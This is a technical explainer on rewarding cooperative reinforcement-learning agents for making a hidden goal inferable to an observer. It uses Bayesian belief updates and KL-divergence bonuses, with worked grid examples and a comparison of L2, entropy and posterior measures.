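# Rewarding agents for being inferable: an observer's KL divergence from a hidden goal as a bonus in cooperative reinforcement learning

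## Background: hidden goals, beliefs and added rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several such programs share a task, sometimes only one knows the goal, and its partners must infer it by watching. A designer can add a bonus to the informed program's ordinary task reward, so that it learns to do the task while making its goal clear. The bonus is positive when an action moves a partner's guess towards the true goal and negative when an action moves the guess away.

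Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a small grid. A leader and a follower have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows that the exit is B. If the leader takes the shortest route, its first five steps are equally good for reaching exit C, so the follower can't tell whether the target is B or C. The follower trails the leader and makes a detour, and the pair needs eighteen moves in total. If the leader instead takes a longer route that reveals B early, the follower recognises the target sooner and takes a shortcut, and the total falls to sixteen.

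The saving is modest, two moves out of eighteen, and comes from a drawn example with no trained agents. The leader walks further than it has to, but the follower saves more moves than the leader adds. A leader that learned only to shorten its own path would never settle on the clearer route, however good it became at this. The saving also depends on the follower watching the leader and drawing the intended conclusion from its steps. Otherwise, the leader's extra moves would be wasted.

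The simplest solution would be to let the leader send a message with the letter B in it. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* why this may not be an option. A message channel uses computation and memory, and in some settings, such as bridge, Hanabi or driving in traffic, explicit communication is difficult or against the rules. Where a reliable channel exists and needs few resources, there is little reason to reward a leader for taking a longer route.

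From here on, the *agent* is the learner that knows the goal (the leader) and the *observer* is the partner that has to infer it (the follower).

### Learning from reward, alone and in a team

A *state* describes the situation at one moment; in the grid it is the position of both players. An *action* is one of the choices open in that state, such as a step up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state. After every action the learner receives a reward, a number that the designer has fixed in advance: a point for reaching the exit, say, and a small charge for each move. What the learner tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

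return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return today, and one that arrives in eight steps adds 0.43, so the learner has a reason to earn points sooner. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Many algorithms can learn a good policy for an MDP. Q-learning, which is common in this literature, keeps a running estimate of how much return each action in each state will lead to, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates.

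Having a team of agents complicates this. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual model, in which every agent acts at each step on what it can observe locally and the team receives one joint reward. The joint reward makes the problem cooperative, and because observations are local, each agent needs its own policy. A hidden goal is a mild case of a local view, since both players in the grid may see the whole board and the observer lacks only the letter of the exit. The partners are also learning, so an action that used to earn a high reward may stop doing so as their policies change. Liu and colleagues consider this instability the hardest part of learning in a team.

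### What the observer believes

The observer's *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible goal, that add up to 1. After each action, the observer updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each goal's probability by how probable the action would be if that were the goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose there are two exits, B and C, and the observer initially assigns each a probability of 0.5 of being the agent's goal. The observer assumes that an agent heading for B would step left with probability 0.8, and an agent heading for C with probability 0.2. When the agent steps left, the observer multiplies each initial belief by the probability of that step, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for B and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for C. Dividing each product by their sum gives new beliefs of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. A second step left raises the belief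 in B to 0.94.

If the agent steps up, and the observer thinks this move is equally probable for either exit, the two products are equal and the belief stays at 0.5. Likewise, during the first five steps of the shortest route, the follower sees every move but learns nothing about whether the goal is B or C.

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are the observer's assumptions about how agents behave, and Bayes' rule does not test them. An observer with different figures would reach a different belief after watching the same two steps. This matters for an agent trying to make its goal clear, because it usually can't see the observer's belief directly and has to estimate it. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) write the estimate as a nested thought in which the robot thinks that the observer thinks that the robot's goal is G. They call this a second-order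 theory of mind, and the estimate is the agent's second-order belief.

### How far the belief is from the truth

To reward an agent for improving the observer's belief, a designer needs a number for how wrong the belief is. The truth can take the same form as a belief, with probability 1 on the true goal and 0 on every other. A distribution of this shape is *one-hot*. The question is then how far apart two probability distributions are, and a common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

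D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes x. Each term takes the ratio of the two probabilities for one outcome, turns it into a logarithm, and weights it by p. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

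If p is the one-hot truth and q is the observer's belief, every term with p(x) = 0 drops out, and the divergence reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal. In the example with B as the true exit, the divergence starts at 0.69 nats (one bit, because the observer considers the two exits equally likely), then falls to 0.22 after the first step left and 0.06 after the second. It is zero if the observer is certain of the true exit, and 6.9 nats, ten times the starting value, if the observer gives the true exit a probability of one in a thousand.

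### Rewards that the task did not ask for

*Reward shaping* means adding a supplement to a task's own reward, usually to speed up learning. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, a beginner gets no feedback until it finds the exit by luck, and small rewards along the way can guide it there. The risk is that the learner pursues these added rewards instead of the exit. In an early case, a learner on a bicycle was rewarded for each bit of progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

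In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a safe form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the learner moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the potentials of the starting and final states remain, and designers normally set the final one to zero. The added reward therefore changes the return by the same amount whatever route the learner takes, so the best policy remains the best. According to the paper's abstract, an added reward of any other form may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

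A bonus for making the agent's goal easy to infer is hard to reconcile with that guarantee. Liu and colleagues say they use shaping to change the policy the agent ends up with, but an added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged can do that only by helping a learner that would otherwise get stuck. Whether a designer needs to help the learner or change the best policy depends on the task reward. If the task reward penalizes the leader for the follower's moves as well as its own, the sixteen-move plan is already the better one, and the added reward only has to help the leader find it. If it penalizes the leader for its own moves alone, the added reward has to change which route is best.

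### Legible and predictable behaviour

The term *legible*, for behaviour that reveals its goal, comes from robotics. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legibility from predictability, which earlier writers had tended to conflate with it. Motion is *predictable* when it matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible when a person who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the opening part of the motion. Dragan and colleagues argued that the two properties often conflict, and their experiments showed that they can.

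Suppose, for example, that a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring objects. The direct reach is the most predictable motion, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either object. Swinging out to the right looks odd, but it makes the right-hand object the obvious target. Similarly, the leader's shortest route in the grid is predictable to anyone who knows that the exit is B, but it doesn't help the follower, who doesn't know this. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) adds that a legible move should be surprising at first, so that the observer looks for an explanation, and much less surprising once the observer has the goal in mind, which distinguishes it from a move that is merely strange.

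*Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, scores a whole motion by averaging the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on earlier moments. Suppose a motion has three steps, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probabilities for the true goal are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.94, the motion scores 0.57. If they are 0.8, 0.94 and 0.94, it scores 0.87. The final probability is the same in both cases, so the second motion scores higher only because it reveals the goal earlier.

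A learner that picks one action at a time needs a score for each action. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), on robots that share control with a human user, uses the logarithm of a ratio, the action's probability under the intended goal divided by its probability under the most confusable rival. In the two-exit example, a step left scores ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and a step that suits both exits equally scores zero. This score does not depend on what the observer already believes, so a second step left scores as much as the first. The KL divergence falls by 0.47 nats at the first step but only 0.16 at the second, because the observer is already fairly sure of the goal by then.

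### Where the bonus came from

The earliest work behind the bonus is on legible robot motion, but the idea of rewarding a learner for being informative came from elsewhere. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, gave an agent a bonus for actions that carry information about its goal. Their agent had no model of its observer, and reversing the sign of the bonus taught it to hide the goal instead. Tian and colleagues modeled the partner and rewarded each agent for bringing the partner's belief closer, in KL divergence, to a one-hot truth about the agent's private information. They tested this on games that included bridge bidding. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, extended legibility from deterministic settings to MDPs with uncertain outcomes. Their *legible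 MDP* makes the observer's belief part of the state and penalizes the agent for the distance between that belief and the one-hot true goal. They list KL divergence as one possible distance but use L2 distance themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent in a maze for reducing the observer's uncertainty, which also falls when the observer becomes sure of the wrong exit. The 2024 preprint with the leader and follower replaced this uncertainty with KL divergence from the true goal and applied the method to teams. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Artificial Intelligence* under the same title. A review by Li (2026), *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, credits the legible MDP with the first idea of a reward based on KL divergence. That seems to overlook Tian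 and colleagues, whose work dates from 2018 and whose bonus is the closest forerunner of the one in the 2025 article.

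## How the observer's belief about the goal is modelled

To pay an agent for improving the observer's belief, a designer needs a rule that turns the agent's actions into a belief. Most of this literature uses the Bayesian update from the two-exit example, and some of it trains a neural network to do the same job. If the observer gives goal g the probability bₜ(g) and then sees the agent take action a in state s, the update is

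bₜ₊₁(g) = π(a|s,g) bₜ(g) / Σₕ π(a|s,h) bₜ(h).

The *likelihood model* π(a|s,g) is the probability the observer assigns to an agent with goal g choosing action a in state s. The sum runs over every possible goal h.

The update divides by this sum, so only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, and an action that is improbable under every goal can still be informative. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, give an example in a maze with two possible goals, A and B. An agent heading for A begins with a detour to the south. Their likelihood model gives that step a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. If the observer initially considered both goals equally likely, its belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

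### A likelihood model that favours efficient actions

The usual way to obtain the likelihoods is to assume that the agent tends to choose actions that serve its goal well:

π(a|s,g) = exp[λQ(s,a,g)] / Σ exp[λQ(s,a′,g)],

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open in state s. Q(s,a,g) is the return that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. This form is called a *softmax*. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the observer expects the best actions. At λ = 0 every action is equally probable whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the best actions.

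Suppose an agent stands in an open grid where each move costs one point, and the observer considers four exits equally likely: B due west, C to the north-west, A due north and D due east. The agent steps left. For B this is the only efficient move, and any other wastes two moves, one to stray and one to come back. For C, left and up are equally good. For A and D, a step left wastes two moves. With λ = 1 the likelihoods of the step are 0.711 for B, 0.440 for C and 0.096 for each of A and D. They add up to about 1.34, and dividing by this total gives beliefs of 0.53, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.07. Other values of λ give different beliefs after the same step:

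| λ | B | C | A | D | Divergence if B is the true exit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| very large | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

Even an observer who thinks the agent never makes a mistake gives B a probability of only 2/3, because half of the agents heading for C would also have stepped left. A higher λ also makes the observer's belief in a goal fall further after a step that doesn't fit that goal. If the agent heading for B steps up first, the belief in B falls to 0.15 with λ = 0.5 and to 0.01 with λ = 2. With a very large λ it falls almost to zero, and later steps can hardly raise it again because Bayes' rule only multiplies the existing belief. This is a problem for an agent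 that takes detours to make its goal clear.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. In Liu and colleagues' experimental maze, each move loses the agent 0.1 points, so two wasted moves lose it 0.2 points, compared with 2 in the grid above. With λ = 1 and this smaller penalty, the observer's belief would match the row for λ = 0.1, and the observer would learn almost nothing from the step.

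Some evidence suggests that people infer goals roughly like this. Miura and Zilberstein cite experiments by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in which people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlated well with the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives. This correlation doesn't show which λ suits a particular observer.

The observer can also judge the whole path so far, instead of one action at a time as in the softmax above. Persiani and Hellström divide the cost of the optimal plan for a goal by the cost of the optimal plan that includes the observed actions, and put this ratio into the exponential. If the agent wastes two moves on the way to a goal ten moves from its start, the ratio is 10/12, or 0.83. For a goal fifty moves away, it is 0.96. The same detour therefore counts for less when the goal is farther away, whereas two wasted moves always have the same weight in the softmax over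 actions.

The observer's belief also depends on whether the likelihood's denominator sums over actions or goals. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), by Faria, Melo and Paiva, introduced PoL-MDP, which plans legible behaviour under uncertainty with less computation. In its likelihood as printed by Liu and colleagues, the denominator sums over goals. Suppose B is four moves away and C is ten. A step up wastes two moves on the way to B and none on the way to C, but with this formula and λ = 1, the observer favours B by about 55 to 1 because B is closer. Summing over actions removes this effect because it compares each action only with the alternatives for the same goal.

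### Learning to recognise goals from past episodes

A designer who cannot compute Q for every goal, or does not know how the agent will actually behave, can learn the belief from past episodes, as long as the true goals are available afterwards as labels. Tian and colleagues train a network that maps the history of play to a belief about the partner's private information. The training data come from self-play, in which the current agents play with one another. Training minimises the KL divergence from the truth to the network's output.

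Suppose 100 training episodes open with the same two steps, and the agent was heading for B in 70 of them and for C in 30. The output with the lowest average loss for that opening is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C. Bayes' rule would give the same beliefs to an observer who knew exactly how often each goal occurs and how the agent behaves under each. The designer does not have to supply a prior, a λ or any action values. But the network has little or no data to support its output for openings that were rare or absent in training.

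Liu and colleagues use both kinds of recogniser. In their maze, where positions and actions are discrete, the follower uses the Bayesian update and adjusts its parameters after each episode, when it learns the true exit. In a second task, with continuous movement and six landmarks, they use a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes the observations and actions one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. The LSTM takes a lot of computation to run, which they give as the reason their method saved little training time in the second task.

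### How the agent finds out what the observer believes

The agent needs an estimate of the observer's belief to compute its bonus. The easiest way to get one is to take it directly from the observer. Tian and colleagues do this through *centralised training*, in which all the learners run inside one program and each agent can consult its partner's belief network. The bonus affects only learning, so after training the agent no longer needs its partner's belief and can act on its own observations.

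If the agents train separately, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the follower's belief about the goal from its actions. If the follower sets off towards C when the goal is elsewhere, it has probably misunderstood. This evidence arrives late, because the follower has to move before the leader can infer anything. It is also indirect, because the follower might head towards C either because it believes C is the goal or because it is still learning to walk round walls. The leader needs a model of the follower's behaviour to tell these apart.

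The agent can also estimate the observer's belief by feeding its own actions into its own belief model. Tian and colleagues tried this in a task with three landmarks, where a Guide knows which landmark is the goal and a Listener has to get there. Each has a separate belief network, trained on different data, and the Guide computes its bonus with its own network. The Guide learned to walk up to the goal, and the Listener learned to follow it. The two networks had the same purpose and were exposed to similar behaviour, so this was a fairly easy case for guessing another's belief from one's own.

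Persiani and Hellström explain that the agent's own model may not be good enough because a plan has to be clear under the observer's model of the robot. That model can differ both from the robot's own description of the task and from the observer's view of what the observer itself could do. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks a robot cannot climb stairs learns nothing about which floor it is heading for from seeing it walk past the staircase, even though the same walk would be strong evidence under the robot's own model.

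*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) compared the two approaches in Avalon, a five-player game with hidden allies and enemies. In one version, the agent used its own view in place of everyone else's. In the other, a learned module estimated separately what each observer thought the agent could see. When the agent planned one belief update ahead, it won 36% of games with its own view and 56% with the separate estimates. When it planned three ahead, it won 42% and 51%. The standard errors are large enough that neither difference is reliable. Avalon also requires a player to inform allies while deceiving enemies, so separate estimates probably help more there than in a fully cooperative task.

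An agent can earn a bonus based on the observer's belief without having access to that belief when it chooses an action. Miura and Zilberstein point out that the best legible policy depends on what the observer currently believes, so their legible MDP includes the belief in the state. The leader in Liu and colleagues' maze receives as input only the two players' positions and the true exit, so the same step from the same positions can earn different bonuses depending on a history that the input leaves out.

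### Fixed and retrained observers

The softmax likelihood describes an agent that pursues its task efficiently and makes occasional mistakes. An agent trained with the bonus deliberately gives up efficiency, so a fixed likelihood model describes it less accurately as training proceeds. Retraining the model on the agent's recent behaviour avoids this, but the bonus for the same action may then change during training.

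In the four-exit grid, suppose the agent steps down whenever its goal is B, even though stepping down is wasteful for all four exits. Under the fixed model with λ = 1, this raises the belief in B only from 0.25 to 0.28, so it earns almost no bonus. A network retrained on episodes in which only agents heading for B stepped down would give B a probability close to 1. Retraining therefore lets the two partners settle on a private code, whereas a fixed model mostly rewards moves that an outsider could interpret from where they lead.

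In some tasks, the designer wants the agents to develop a code. In bridge, for example, the meaning of a bid depends on convention. Tian and colleagues collect episodes with the current policy, train the belief network on them, hold that network fixed while they improve the policy, and repeat. Their agents developed their own conventions. When one player bid one club, for instance, its partner raised its estimate of that player's high cards in clubs. Agents whose belief network was not updated after the first round bid worse, even with the same number of policy updates.

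The benefit in bridge came from partners who had trained together. A fixed model may be better for a robot that will meet strangers, since they have not seen the training episodes and are likely to start by assuming that the robot moves efficiently.

### More than one observer

When several partners watch the same agent, Liu and colleagues combine the partners' beliefs into one by multiplying each belief by a weight, adding up the results and dividing by the number of partners. The weights let the agent pay more attention to the partners whose help matters most. They must average 1 for the result to be a probability distribution. If they added up to 1, as is more usual, the combined belief for two partners would total 0.5.

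Averaging the observers' beliefs can hide a serious misunderstanding. Suppose one observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.98, and another, almost certain of the wrong goal, gives it 0.02. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 and its divergence is 0.69 nats, the same as for two observers who are both undecided between two goals. If the designer instead computes a divergence for each observer and then takes the average, the first pair scores 1.97 (the mean of 0.02 and 3.91), and the undecided pair still scores 0.69.

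The order of these two operations also changes the agent's incentives. With averaged beliefs, moving the first observer's belief from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the bonus as much as moving the second's from 0.02 to 0.03. With averaged divergences, the second improvement raises it about forty times as much as the first. If the task fails unless every observer reaches the right exit, averaging the divergences is clearly better. If one good helper is enough, an agent with averaged divergences may waste effort on its most confused partner. The published experiments don't show which works better, because neither of Liu and colleagues' tasks has two observers watching the same agent. In the task with three agents, the second watches the first and the third watches only the second.

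Other work models each observer separately. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* computes a score for each observer from the part of the path that observer can see, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. Sane and colleagues keep a separate belief for each observer and train a network to estimate how valuable the whole set of beliefs is for the task. They also suggest giving less weight to observers whose beliefs the agent can't estimate well.

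### What the model takes for granted

The Bayesian version of the bonus relies on seven assumptions. Learned recognisers relax some of them.

1. The observer has a finite list of possible goals, and the true goal is on it. If it is missing, the beliefs still add up to 1, so the observer can become confident in whichever listed goal resembles it most. For a continuous range of goals, Sane and colleagues note that the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral, which a program would normally have to approximate.

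2. The goal stays the same for the whole episode. Tian and colleagues state this as a simplification. In Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a leader works through a sequence of food items and the follower has to infer the next one each time. Evidence about the last item would mislead a follower that carried it over.

3. The agent knows where the observer's belief starts. Liu and colleagues assume that every goal is equally likely at first. In the two-exit example, a step left took the belief in B from 0.5 to 0.8, but an observer who started at 0.1 would only reach 0.31.

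4. The observer sees every action. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, objected that earlier methods for legible motion assumed an all-seeing observer, when people watch a robot from one particular place. If the observer sees where the agent ends up but not which action it attempted, Miura and Zilberstein sum over all the actions that could have led there. In their maze the agent sometimes veers off course by accident, so a single movement is weaker evidence of intent.

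5. The likelihoods are right. For the observer to reach the correct goal, they have to match the agent's behaviour. For the agent to earn its bonus for the right actions, they have to match the way the observer interprets behaviour, even if the observer is mistaken. Tian and colleagues left the effect of differences between partners' belief models to future work.

6. The observer remembers everything. Tian and colleagues found that bridge players who could recall only the latest bid scored worse than players with the full history. PoL-MDP avoids the assumption by scoring each action as if the observer had seen nothing before it. Memory has a cost of its own, since an observer who has learned something on the way round a loop won't hold the same belief when the agent returns to its starting point, as Liu and colleagues' argument for a bounded bonus requires.

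7. The observer is cooperative and does not suspect that the agent is signalling. Most models of goal recognition assume that the agent acts as if nobody were watching, which Miura and Zilberstein call the keyhole setting. They give the example of an agent that walks towards Y to plant a false belief: an observer who sees through this may conclude that the real goal is X. A helpful agent can run into the same trouble if its partner takes an exaggerated detour for a trick.

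## Measuring how far the belief is from the true goal

In the two-exit example, the KL divergence was 0.69 nats when the observer considered both exits equally likely. That calculation put the one-hot truth first and the belief second. Several papers on legibility print the opposite order, which makes the divergence infinite for the same belief.

### Truth first or belief first

With the true distribution as the first argument, the KL divergence is −ln b(g*), where g* is the true goal. This is finite as long as the observer gives the true goal nonzero probability. Bayes' rule with a softmax likelihood and a finite λ never reduces a nonzero probability to zero, so the divergence becomes infinite only through numerical rounding or if the observer rules out the true goal completely.

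With the belief first, every goal that the observer still considers possible carries weight, and the truth gives each wrong one a probability of zero:

D(belief‖truth) = Σ b(g) ln [b(g) / truth(g)].

If the observer gives even one wrong goal a probability of 0.001, this sum is infinite. An observer who is 99.9% sure of the right exit therefore gets the same score as one who is 99.9% sure of the wrong exit. The sum is finite only when the observer is certain of the right goal, and then it is zero. This makes it unsuitable as a reward, which has to distinguish better beliefs from worse ones.

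The 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues writes the belief as the first argument of the divergence in the objective, the bonus for each step, the algorithm and the argument that the bonus is bounded. The follower starts with equal belief in every exit, so the divergence as printed is infinite from the beginning. The bonus for the first step is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The preprint gives no smoothing constant that would prevent this. Since the experiments produced trained agents, the program presumably computed something other than the printed formula.

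*Guess what I'm doing* and the review by Li print the same order when they describe the legible MDP. Miura and Zilberstein don't specify an order. In one version of their model, the agent ends the task with a "declare" action, which is available only at its goal. They point out that the observer becomes certain of the true goal only after this declaration. With the belief first, the penalty would be infinite at every step before the end, so every policy would score minus infinity.

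Persiani and Hellström avoid the problem by using cross-entropy, −Σ truth(g) ln b(g). Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution. Here the first distribution is one-hot, so its entropy is zero and the result is again −ln b(g*). Li reproduces a formula that compares policies instead of goals, taken from another paper by Persiani and Hellström. It has the same form, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the agent's real policy.

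### What a smoothing constant does

A programmer who meets a division by zero will often replace the zeros with a small number ε. With n goals, the smoothed truth gives ε to each wrong goal and 1 − (n − 1)ε to the true one. The belief-first divergence then becomes

Σ b(g) ln b(g) − b(g*) ln [1 − (n − 1)ε] + (1 − b(g*)) ln (1/ε).

The first term is minus the *entropy* of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(g) ln b(g), which measures how undecided the observer is. Entropy is zero for a certain observer and ln n for one who considers all n goals equally likely. The second term is close to zero when ε is small. This leaves

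D(belief‖smoothed truth) ≈ (1 − b(g*)) ln (1/ε) − H(b).

For four equally likely goals and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the result is 0.75 × 23.03 − 1.39, or about 15.9 nats. The same belief's divergence in the other direction is 1.39 nats. The larger figure depends mostly on ε, and would be 9.0 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 3.8 with ε = 10⁻³. Changing ε therefore scales the bonus much as changing the weight β does, so a reader who knows only β can't tell how large the bonus was.

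In Liu and colleagues' maze, which has four exits, each move loses the agent 0.1 points and success earns 1 point. Suppose the leader takes the follower from complete indecision to certainty. With β = 0.1 and the truth as the divergence's first argument, the leader earns a total bonus of 0.14 points, less than the 0.2 points lost on a two-move detour. With the belief as the first argument and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the bonus is 1.6 points, which equals the loss from sixteen moves and exceeds the reward for success. Liu and colleagues found that the team's reward fell sharply when they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1. The larger bonus would explain this drop more easily, which is weak evidence that their program used something like the smoothed form. The drop could have had other causes, such as the history that the leader's input leaves out.

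Retuning β can correct the size of the smoothed bonus, but not how the bonus varies with the observer's belief. When the observer is undecided, the first step left in the two-exit example lowers the truth-first divergence by 0.47 nats and the smoothed belief-first divergence by 6.7. When the observer has almost ruled out B, the same step raises its belief in B from 0.01 to only 0.04. The truth-first divergence then falls by 1.36 nats, nearly three times as much as before, while the smoothed one falls by 0.77, about a ninth as much as before. The truth-first bonus therefore gives an agent a strong incentive to start correcting a serious misunderstanding, whereas most of the smoothed bonus comes later, when the observer is close to changing its mind.

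It isn't obvious which shape is better. An observer who gives B a probability of 0.04 will still head for C, so the first correcting step has no immediate effect on the task. But the observer can't get from 0.01 to 0.8 without such steps, and a learner finds them more easily if each one is rewarded immediately.

A larger ε brings the two scales closer together, but it also lowers the probability that the smoothed truth assigns to the true goal. With four goals and ε = 0.1, that probability is only 0.7. An observer certain of the true goal is then 0.36 nats away from the smoothed truth, and the agent loses some of its bonus if it makes the observer more than 70% sure.

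The truth-first divergence may also need a constant, in case b(g*) is rounded to zero. The programmer can replace any belief below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the divergence to about 23 nats. This doesn't change the divergence for beliefs above the floor, whereas smoothing in the belief-first direction changes it for nearly every belief.

### Other measures on the same beliefs

KL divergence is one of several ways to score a belief. The table compares five measures over a short run in the two-exit example, where B is the true exit. A wall that the observer doesn't know about forces the agent to step right first, which the observer takes as evidence for C. The agent then steps left three times.

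| Step | Belief in B | KL, truth first | KL, belief first, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | L2 distance | Entropy | Single-action posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.69 | 10.8 | 0.71 | 0.69 | none |
| Right | 0.20 | 1.61 | 17.9 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.69 | 10.8 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.22 | 4.1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

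The posterior in the last column is itself a reward, so higher is better. For the other measures, the agent does well when the number falls. Both KL columns and the L2 column rise after the misleading step and fall after each step to the left. The entropy column falls after the misleading step, and the last column has the same value for all three steps to the left.

### L2 distance

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the belief and the truth, each written as a list with one number per goal. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move is to unstack the S, but this is consistent with both words. An agent that minimises the L2 distance starts by putting the R on the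 A, which makes RAMS harder to spell and so reveals the goal earlier.

The L2 distance can't exceed √2, about 1.41, however wrong the observer is. If the belief in the true exit drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the truth-first divergence rises by 2.3 nats, while the L2 distance with two exits rises only from 1.40 to 1.41. L2 is therefore safer when the likelihood model is doubtful, because a few badly modelled steps can't produce a very large penalty. For the same reason, the agent earns little reward under L2 for starting to correct an observer who is almost sure of the wrong goal.

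Unlike the truth-first divergence, L2 also depends on how the observer divides its belief among the wrong goals. Suppose the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.25. If it also gives 0.25 to each of three wrong goals, the L2 distance is 0.87. If it gives 0.75 to a single wrong goal, the distance is 1.06. The truth-first divergence is 1.39 nats in both cases. The difference can matter to the task because an observer in the second case will probably set off for the wrong exit, while one in the first may wait for more evidence.

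The measures also respond differently to the number of goals. For an observer who considers all goals equally likely, the truth-first divergence rises from 1.39 nats with four goals to 4.61 with a hundred, while the L2 distance rises only from 0.87 to 0.995. A designer who adds goals to a task may therefore have to lower β to keep a KL bonus the same size relative to the task reward, but can leave β almost unchanged with L2.

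### Entropy reduction

In 2023, Liu and colleagues rewarded their agent for reducing the observer's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the observer's belief. They compute the entropy before an action and subtract the expected entropy after it, averaged over the next states that the observer considers possible. This formula does not include the true goal. Swapping the probabilities of B and C leaves the entropy unchanged, so the agent earns as much for a belief of 0.8 in the wrong exit as for a belief of 0.8 in the right one.

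In the table, the misleading step to the right lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.50, so the agent earns a bonus of 0.19. The next step corrects the observer, and the agent loses the same 0.19, because the observer has to become less sure of C before it can become sure of B. The more confident the observer is in the wrong exit, the larger the penalty for correcting it. When the observer's probability for the true exit rises from 0.02 to 0.5, the agent loses 0.60 under the entropy bonus but gains 3.2 under the truth-first bonus.

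This could matter in Liu and colleagues' own six-exit maze. On the route learned by ordinary Q-learning, the observer is likely to mistake the goal for exit B during steps 7 to 9, and doesn't recognise the real goal, F, until step 11. An entropy bonus would have rewarded the observer's growing confidence in B. Even so, the agent they trained with this bonus took a route that revealed F by step 8.

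The task probably helps here, because an agent that has to finish at F will normally produce strong evidence for F at some point, and it is then penalized for undoing any earlier confidence in B. This protection fails if the episode ends before the observer's belief shifts to F, or if wrong likelihoods keep it from ever shifting. The agent knows its own goal, so a designer has little reason to leave the goal out of the bonus.

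If the 2024 program by Liu and colleagues did smooth the printed KL formula, it still includes the entropy bonus, but with the sign reversed. The smoothed divergence contains −H(b), so its fall after an action equals the rise in b(g*) multiplied by ln(1/ε), minus the entropy reduction. For the last step left in the table, this is 3.25 − 0.28 = 2.97. The agent therefore receives slightly less reward for the same rise in b(g*) if the observer also becomes more certain, though the difference matters little when ε is tiny.

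### The goal posterior for a single action

*Guess what I'm doing* defines the reward for an action as the probability of the true goal given only that action and the current state. With equal prior probabilities and the likelihoods of the two-exit example, a step left always earns 0.8 and a step right 0.2. The reward is the same whether the observer gave B a probability of 0.2 or 0.94 before the step.

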